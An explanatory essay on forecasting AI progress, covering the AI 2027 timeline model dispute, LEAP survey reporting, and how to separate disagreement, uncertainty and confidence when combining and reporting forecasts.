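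| Outcome | Squared error of the mean | Disagreement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| 70% | 900 | 3 | 903 |

Disagreement is the same in every row because it depends only on the forecasts. If the outcome is 70%, even the highest forecast is 27 points too low, although the ten people's forecasts are typically less than 2 points from their mean.

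LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, missed in this way. Todd expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. The best AI system had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

A shared error can come from an event nobody could have foreseen or from a mistake everybody made, and a single result doesn't show which. Over many questions, unforeseeable events should push outcomes above the forecasts about as often as below them, while a shared mistake should keep forecasts wrong in the same direction. Lahiri and colleagues assume that bias fades as forecasters gain experience, and they found very little bias in American forecasts of growth and inflation. But every few months, economic forecasters learn how accurate they were. People making forecasts now about AI in 2040 get no such feedback,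 so a shared bias could last much longer.

### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Most economic surveys ask only for a single best guess, so researchers often use disagreement between forecasters as a substitute for uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng showed in 2010 that a typical forecaster's uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of common shocks, which are later events that affect everyone's error equally. Disagreement therefore tracks uncertainty only while that variance stays small or steady.

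For example, suppose individual errors always have a standard deviation of 2 points, while common shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point in calm years and 6 points in a crisis. The total variance rises from 5 in calm years to 40 in the crisis, but the variance from disagreement stays at 4, so its share of the uncertainty falls from 80% to 10%.

Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, tested disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Each quarter, just over 40 people forecast growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area a year ahead. They give a single number for each and spread probability over a set of ranges. Rich and Tracy measured a person's uncertainty by the spread of their probabilities, and disagreement by the average distance between that person's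 forecast and everyone else's.

In surveys from 1999 to 2017, the link between disagreement and uncertainty was too weak to be useful, both before and after the global financial crisis. This counts against another prediction by Lahiri and Sheng, that the link should be stronger in calm periods. Some people were consistently more confident than others, so uncertainty was partly a lasting personal trait, while disagreement tended to rise and fall across the whole panel.

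Evidence from other surveys is more mixed. Rich and Tracy describe a study of the Bank of England's survey that found a strong correlation once the data included the financial crisis. Most of the correlation came from a few observations at the start of the crisis, and the researchers concluded that large jumps in disagreement are informative but small movements are not.

An earlier version of the European study, *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017), found that most of the variation in accuracy depended on the date of the survey, because some periods were hard for everyone to forecast. Within a survey, people whose forecasts were far from the others' tended to be less accurate. People who stated more uncertainty did not make worse single-number forecasts. Disagreement can therefore help identify who is likely to do worse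 than the rest of the group, but it is a poor guide to how large the whole group's errors will be.

Asking people for their own ranges helps only if those ranges are wide enough. Rich and Tracy cite a 2015 study of the same European survey that found signs of overconfidence in the ranges. So if LEAP's experts agreed more next year and also gave narrower ranges, that would not be enough to show that AI had become easier to predict.

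### Uncertain inputs and uncertain form

A forecaster who assumes that the forecasting model is right may give too narrow a range. Someone who extends a straight line may be unsure of its inputs, which are the slope and starting value. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's form, such as whether the trend is a straight line.

Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark was 10%, 14%, 21% and 27% in four successive years. One analyst fits a straight line and gets 9.3 + 5.8t, where t is the number of years since the first score. Another fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then faster, and then levels off:

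score = C/(1 + e^−(a + bt))

C is the ceiling that the score approaches. If C is 100%, the best fit has a = −2.20 and b = 0.41. A third analyst thinks that many of the problems are beyond the reach of AI and sets C at 40%, which gives a = −1.15 and b = 0.62.

| Curve | Largest miss on a past score | Three years after the last score | Seven years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.1 points | 44% | 67% |
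| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 0.9 points | 56% | 87% |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | 0.8 points | 37% | 40% |

The three curves fit the past almost equally well, but after seven years their forecasts are up to 47 points apart. The early scores are of very little use for estimating the ceiling, because the curves separate only later.

An analyst who trusted the straight line could still allow for noise in the scores and uncertainty in the slope and starting value. The middle half of the resulting distribution for the seventh year would run from 64% to 70%. Even the 95% range, from 51% to 83%, would exclude both of the other forecasts.

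Where structural uncertainty shows up depends on which curves the panellists use. If each panellist chooses a different curve, it shows up as disagreement. If each considers all three, it shows up as individual uncertainty. If everyone uses the straight line, it shows up in neither.

Todd made both kinds of mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was an error in an input, the speed of the trend. He also made an error of form, because he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who instead expects a score of 10% to rise by another two points will forecast 12%.

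### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published its *AI 2027* scenario with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two forecasting models extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. The horizon started at 15 minutes and at first doubled every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while another author thought 1.5 months would be enough.

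The authors gave most of the weight to two forms of growth, in roughly equal shares. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under their "superexponential" growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total stays below 45 months however large n is, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months. The table shows how long each form takes to reach the two authors' thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out the forecasting model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

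| Time horizon needed | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

The authors' thresholds differed by a factor of 80. This difference moves the forecast date by 28 months under exponential growth, but by only 8 months under superexponential growth. Assuming superexponential growth therefore made a large disagreement about an input look unimportant.

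In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised this equation at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The curve becomes infinite on the same date regardless of where it starts. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this test changes only one of two linked inputs. If AI were still that weak, its horizon would also be doubling more slowly, so the whole curve should move to a later date. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it gives no reason to think each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it had spent little time considering other equations.

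A more serious criticism is that the data don't show which type of curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with a plausible rationale for which data to trust, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

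Its case for superexponential growth therefore rests on theory. An AI system that can do every task people can, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon by METR's definition. Reaching infinity by a finite date requires growth faster than exponential. The authors also think that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because long tasks all depend on planning and correcting mistakes. titotal thinks it more likely that long tasks are harder for AI to learn, because there are fewer examples and tutorials for them.

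The argument from infinity is sound if such an AI system arrives, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. It also depends on measuring tasks by how long people need to do them. Some critics turned out to be thinking of a task's inherent difficulty, such as its number of steps. By that measure, some tasks might always be too hard for any AI system.

Other faults were easier to settle. According to titotal, the code implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one author had estimated that AI tools added only 3% to 30%. This came from a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from a second critic, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

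The second forecasting model had a problem with the ceiling it assumed for scores on the research benchmark RE-Bench. Its write-up included a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 to forecast when AI would reach 1.5, the estimated score of the best human. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The code did not use the curve, because the authors had entered their own estimates of the date. They told titotal that the curve had "informed" those estimates.

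### How the forecast changed afterwards

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the arrival of the superhuman coder about three to five years later than the original had. In the comparison with a five-year gap, about two years came from assuming that AI would have a smaller effect on research before it could fully automate coding. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a new allowance for the computing power that experiments need each added about a year. The group said these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had.

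The new model's forecasts still depended heavily on the assumed form of growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, found that switching from superexponential to exponential growth would delay the predicted arrival of an "automated coder" by five years, to 2034. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The inputs mattered nearly as much. With exponential growth and the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the predicted date was 2030.

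New inputs soon brought the dates forward. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, depending on the author. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), the group added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about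 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

By November the expected dates were earlier still. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the most aggressive, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

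If the authors are right about 2027, that will not show that their original equation was right, because their latest change came from evidence about how much AI speeds up research, not from the curve that titotal criticised. Titotal's examples also did not show that an early date was unlikely, since three of the six curves reached the lower of the two authors' thresholds by mid-2027. Doubt about the form of a trend is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, not a reason to confidently expect slow progress.

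### Finding out why forecasts differ

Five checks can help distinguish misunderstandings, disagreement and shared error. They work best in this order, because comparing forecasters' models makes little sense if the forecasters are answering different questions.

1. Check that people read the question alike, for example by asking how they would resolve some borderline cases. If their forecasts converge after a clarification, they had disagreed partly about words. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found that its published notes implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns in AI development, while some of its authors had assumed there would be none. Definitions can matter by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for AI being able to fully automate every occupation. Some of that gap may be a misunderstanding,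 but some respondents may really believe that an occupation is more than a collection of tasks.

2. Share information and ask again. If people converge, they may have lacked one another's information, or they may be conforming to the group. If they stay apart, they probably interpret the evidence differently. Rich and Tracy cite a 2010 study of American economic forecasters in which differences in information mattered relatively little and differences in prior beliefs mattered a lot. Sharing can also increase shared error, for example if everyone receives the same outdated baseline.

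3. Ask for forecasts under fixed scenarios, such as a time horizon that doubles every four months until 2029. If people agree within each scenario but not overall, they disagree about which scenario will happen. If they still differ within a scenario, they may disagree about its consequences, or they may have imagined different details that the description left open.

4. Change the forecasting model and keep the data the same. If a straight line and a logistic curve give very different answers, the choice of form matters, and a range based on one of them is too narrow. If the answers are close, the forecast is robust only to the alternatives tried. The AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged when time horizon, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. But all three methods fed into the same larger forecasting model, and the same people chose the inputs. The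 authors say that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

5. Backtest the forecasting model by giving it only the data available at an earlier date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Only this check uses outcomes, so only this one can reveal shared error directly. If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the form or a shared input is probably wrong. If the misses are scattered, noise or one-off events are more likely.

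A good backtest can still mislead, because an analyst who has seen the data may have chosen a curve that fits it, or because the trend may change. After the bug fix, the AI Futures Project's superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better, while its exponential curve matched them worse. The authors said they had been lucky, since they had not tested either curve against past data before publishing. They gave the comparison limited weight because it relies on a few noisy measurements.

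New results provide a fairer test, but the score depends on how the analyst combines them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grouped related predictions and estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the grouped figure, but all three are below 100%, so it is clearer that the scenario was too fast than by how much.

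### Uncertain forecasts and the limits of AI systems

A wide range of forecasts shows that people are unsure what AI will be able to do, but it does not measure what AI systems cannot do. For example, the experts' wide range for the 2030 FrontierMath score came from their own uncertainty, and AI had reached roughly the top of that range by September 2026.

Evaluations measure the abilities of AI systems by giving them tasks and recording how often they succeed. METR's time horizon for the preview of Mythos is one such measurement. LEAP's question about "cognitive limitations" instead records what panellists believe about the limits of AI. If most experts thought that AI systems learned poorly from experience, that would be a good reason to test for this weakness, but measuring it would still require the test.

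Evaluations also have limits. As titotal notes, METR's human testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, so AI systems would have shorter time horizons if they were compared with experienced specialists. Kokotajlo adds that the people who attempted the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that METR's curve-fitting method can lower a system's time horizon when the system gets better at some tasks.

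Long tasks are also expensive to build, and METR has to pay people to attempt them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might effectively give up measuring time horizons by 2027. If nobody tests AI systems on tasks that take people a year, there will be no test evidence either way on whether AI can do them. Forecasters would have to extrapolate from shorter tasks, and their answers would again depend on which curve they chose.

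## How should a combined forecast be reported?

Most readers see only a summary of a forecast, and a summary can mislead even when the survey was done carefully. In November 2025 and again in February 2026, critics raised this problem with the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of LEAP.

### A share of votes or a probability?

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The organisers asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented the average answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

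titotal, who had also criticised the AI 2027 forecast, took up an objection that another reader had raised first: a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

A panellist might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. That is also their best answer, because LEAP scored this question by squared error. If it had used absolute error, their best answer would have been 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

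The calculation also works backwards. The table shows what a panellist's own probability of rapid progress would be if they answered 23%, given different beliefs about how the panel will vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Within weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on many other questions.

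Both replies are reasonable, but new wording cannot correct the answers of people who misread the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel misread it, and nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% is probably a mixture of predicted votes and personal probabilities. titotal suggested asking in future for both each person's own probability, which shows what they believe, and a forecast of the panel's vote, which organisers can score.

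The scenarios' names also caused problems. Murphy and colleagues' first version described slow progress as a "plateau at close-to-current levels". But the full scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and one critic thought even this much progress by 2030 was very unlikely. A co-author replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Panellists could not answer "none of these", so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to choose among the three.

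### Were superforecasters "bullish" about AI forecasters?

In February 2026 the institute published LEAP's forecasts of when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' 2024 results on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on progress in automated forecasting.

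Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of the forecasters who gave early dates did not think the result would mean much. In their written reasons, superforecasters said that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where AI benefits from quick access to records. They also said that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. If 20 systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 5% chance of looking better, at least one would look better with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

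The institute's summary did give the dates correctly and say that the significance of the achievement "is debated", and the full report explained why. Not every superforecaster thought the test was easy for AI. One wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". In July 2026, Alexander reported that a few of the best superforecasters were no longer confident of beating AI systems.

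Superforecasters expected AI to pass this particular test sooner than the other groups did. Many readers would take "bullish" to mean that superforecasters had the highest opinion of AI's judgement, which the dates do not show. Adding "partly because some think the test favours AI" would have prevented most of the confusion.

Good Judgment's own article has a smaller problem of the same kind. It describes superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI system scored 0.59, where lower is better. The AI system's score was 48% higher, but the superforecasters' score was only 32% lower. Readers who see both scores can make either comparison.

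The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by July an AI system had passed the superforecasters on those questions for the first time. Good Judgment replied that some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, resemble the questions generated from data series. It also complained that the institute had put its caveats too far down a thread on X for casual readers to notice. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. Good Judgment wants a contest in which people can also discuss and update their forecasts.

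### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

The superforecasters' early dates and their doubts about the test were separate judgements. Some organisations have formal rules for keeping a probability separate from the strength of the evidence behind it. The best-known rules are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

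*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use these ratings to assign a confidence level, from very low to very high. Likelihood is a separate scale for the probability of an outcome. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level or likelihood. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

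US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also called ICD 203. It defines likelihood as the chance that an event will occur. Confidence concerns the basis for that judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

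Agreement among forecasters should not be enough to justify high confidence. For example, two panels might each forecast a 10% chance of an event, with the members of each panel in exact agreement. The first panel has records of 1,000 similar cases, in 100 of which the event occurred. The second has records of ten cases, in one of which it occurred. If the event then occurs in three new cases in a row, the first panel's rate rises to 103/1,003, or 10.3%, and the second's to 4/13, or 31%. The second panel's forecast rested on much weaker evidence, and recruiting more people to look at the same ten cases would not have strengthened it.

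Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to become overconfident in a shared view, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before talking. They add that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty.

By these standards, forecasts of when AGI will arrive have limited evidence behind them, because there are no earlier cases to count and different growth curves fit the same data. The IPCC guidance allows authors to publish a probability distribution from a formal survey of experts only if their confidence in it is high or very high. A LEAP report can still publish the panel's percentiles as an accurate description of what its members believe, but it should not present them as a well-supported distribution of AGI arrival dates.

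### The trouble with verbal scales

Both organisations also assign words to ranges of probability, but the ranges differ. The IPCC uses "likely" for 66–100%, while ICD 203 defines it as 55–80%. The table applies the two scales to LEAP's ninth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. A catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity.

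| Forecast | Median | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI harm event by 2050, experts | 62% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| Major AI harm event by 2050, superforecasters | 70% | Likely | Likely |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, experts | 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, experts | 2% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
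| Catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, experts | 0.08% | Exceptionally unlikely | No term |

On the IPCC scale, the two groups seem to disagree about a major harm event, although their medians are only 8 points apart. The same scale does not show the fivefold difference in catastrophic risk between slow and rapid progress. ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, and many forecasts of catastrophe are that low.

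Probability terms also mean different things to different readers. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret terms such as "unlikely" differently depending on how serious the outcome would be, and prefer to give a full distribution or a numerical range where there is enough information. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for US agencies to rethink their terms so that customers find them useful and analysts can apply them easily.

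Confidence levels have had critics inside the intelligence agencies. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels without clear criteria, and its main conclusions were wrong. Under later rules, analysts were supposed to explain each level, but agencies defined the levels differently, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

A deeper criticism is that likelihood and confidence depend on many of the same things. An analyst who writes that AGI is almost certain by 2040, but adds that confidence is low, has not let the weak evidence affect the probability. Reporting the two separately still helps with less extreme forecasts, since a 50% forecast could come from a long record or from ignorance. For AI forecasts, the best compromise is to give the probability as a number and describe the evidence in a sentence or two, without a label such as "moderate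 confidence".

### What a report should state

Each of the following items prevents a particular misreading.

1. **The exact question, its resolution rule and the survey dates.** Otherwise readers may think that an event has already happened. LEAP's ninth survey asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released both.

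2. **Who was asked, and how many answered.** Many readers will take "experts" to mean AI researchers, but policy researchers were the largest of LEAP's four expert groups. The number of answers also shows whether the survey could have detected a difference between experts and superforecasters.

3. **Each group's median.** A merged median can hide the view of the smaller group.

4. **The spread of those individual central estimates.** This shows how far people disagree, but readers may mistake it for the uncertainty of the forecast. Murphy and colleagues' main chart shows the 10th to 90th percentiles of experts' central estimates, with a warning that these are not confidence intervals. Even if 80% of experts have central estimates inside a band, the outcome may have much less than an 80% chance of falling there.

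5. **The range a typical individual gave.** Without it, readers may take close medians as a sign that the forecasters are sure.

6. **The rule for combining answers.** Murphy and colleagues' first report used "23%" for two different things. One was the average predicted share of votes for rapid progress. The other was the share of experts whose central forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030 was at least 90%. Neither is a probability. An expert with the typical answers, 75% as the central estimate and 93% as the 75th percentile, sees more than a one-in-four chance of a score of at least 90%, but is not among that 23%.

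7. **The assumptions that forecasters shared.** Readers may otherwise treat similar forecasts as independent confirmation. ODNI asks analysts to state any assumption that holds an argument together, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name the signs that would change their judgement. A forecast that extends METR's time-horizon trend could state the assumed doubling time and how far the date would move if doubling took twice as long.

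8. **Past accuracy on similar questions.** This stops readers from assuming that a good record in geopolitics carries over to AI. The report should also give the direction of past errors, since forecasters who have repeatedly expected too little AI progress may be doing so again.

When a survey repeats a question, its report should also explain how the answers changed. LEAP's average forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast on the ten-level scale. Of the rest, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

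### Correcting a headline

A newspaper could summarise LEAP's 2026 forecasts as "Experts and superforecasters agree on AGI by 2050". The headline leaves out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, and it suggests that both groups are fairly sure of the date. A short, correct version would be:

> In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI, meaning affordable AI that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same assumption, the typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2039 and the same chance that it happens after 2065. Combined with the 80% figure, these dates imply roughly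 a 40% chance by 2050. Nobody can yet test forecasts this long, and both groups have underestimated recent AI progress.

The same multiplication puts the typical expert's probability of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Another 20% falls between 2065 and 2100, and the remaining 20% is the chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

These figures are rough because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. For example, three people might put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three people's overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median. It followed that order in the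 ninth survey, where it calculated AI's share of each person's total catastrophic risk and then took the median.

The definition of AGI also needs care. The main text of the institute's article defines AGI by comparison with a professional in the top tenth, but a footnote refers to "top human performance", a higher standard. The question resolves by a vote, so the 80% is the chance that panellists will recognise AGI, which could differ from the chance that it exists.

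If there is only room for a headline, "Experts and superforecasters see roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050" is about as short as the original and much more accurate.

### When is one number enough?

Decision-makers may object that they have to choose, and that eight items and two medians don't help them do so. ODNI's standards also require a clear main message at the start. Karger suggests working through a decision with each group's numbers, which shows when one number is enough.

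Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 is above 10%. The experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70% are both far above that, so any average of them would support adopting it. If the threshold were 65%, the two forecasts would lead to different choices, and reporting only a combined number would hide this.

A single number can also hide an important condition. The experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If a costly precaution is justified only when the risk is above 5%, their forecasts support it only under rapid progress. A government that knows this could prepare the precaution now and introduce it only if progress turns out to be rapid, but it would have to recognise rapid progress in time.

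The tails matter most when a mistake in one direction does much more harm than a mistake in the other. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Suppose a fund had to cover all these losses, and each dollar of shortfall cost it three times as much as each unused dollar. Its average cost would be lowest with a reserve of $93 billion, the 75th percentile. A reserve of $70 billion would be best only if shortfalls and surpluses were equally costly.

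A median forecast can show no change even when the main risk is in the tail. The median expert expects about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same as today. Under rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four will be, and a 5% chance that at least five will be. Someone planning a long-term alliance would need those two probabilities more than the median.
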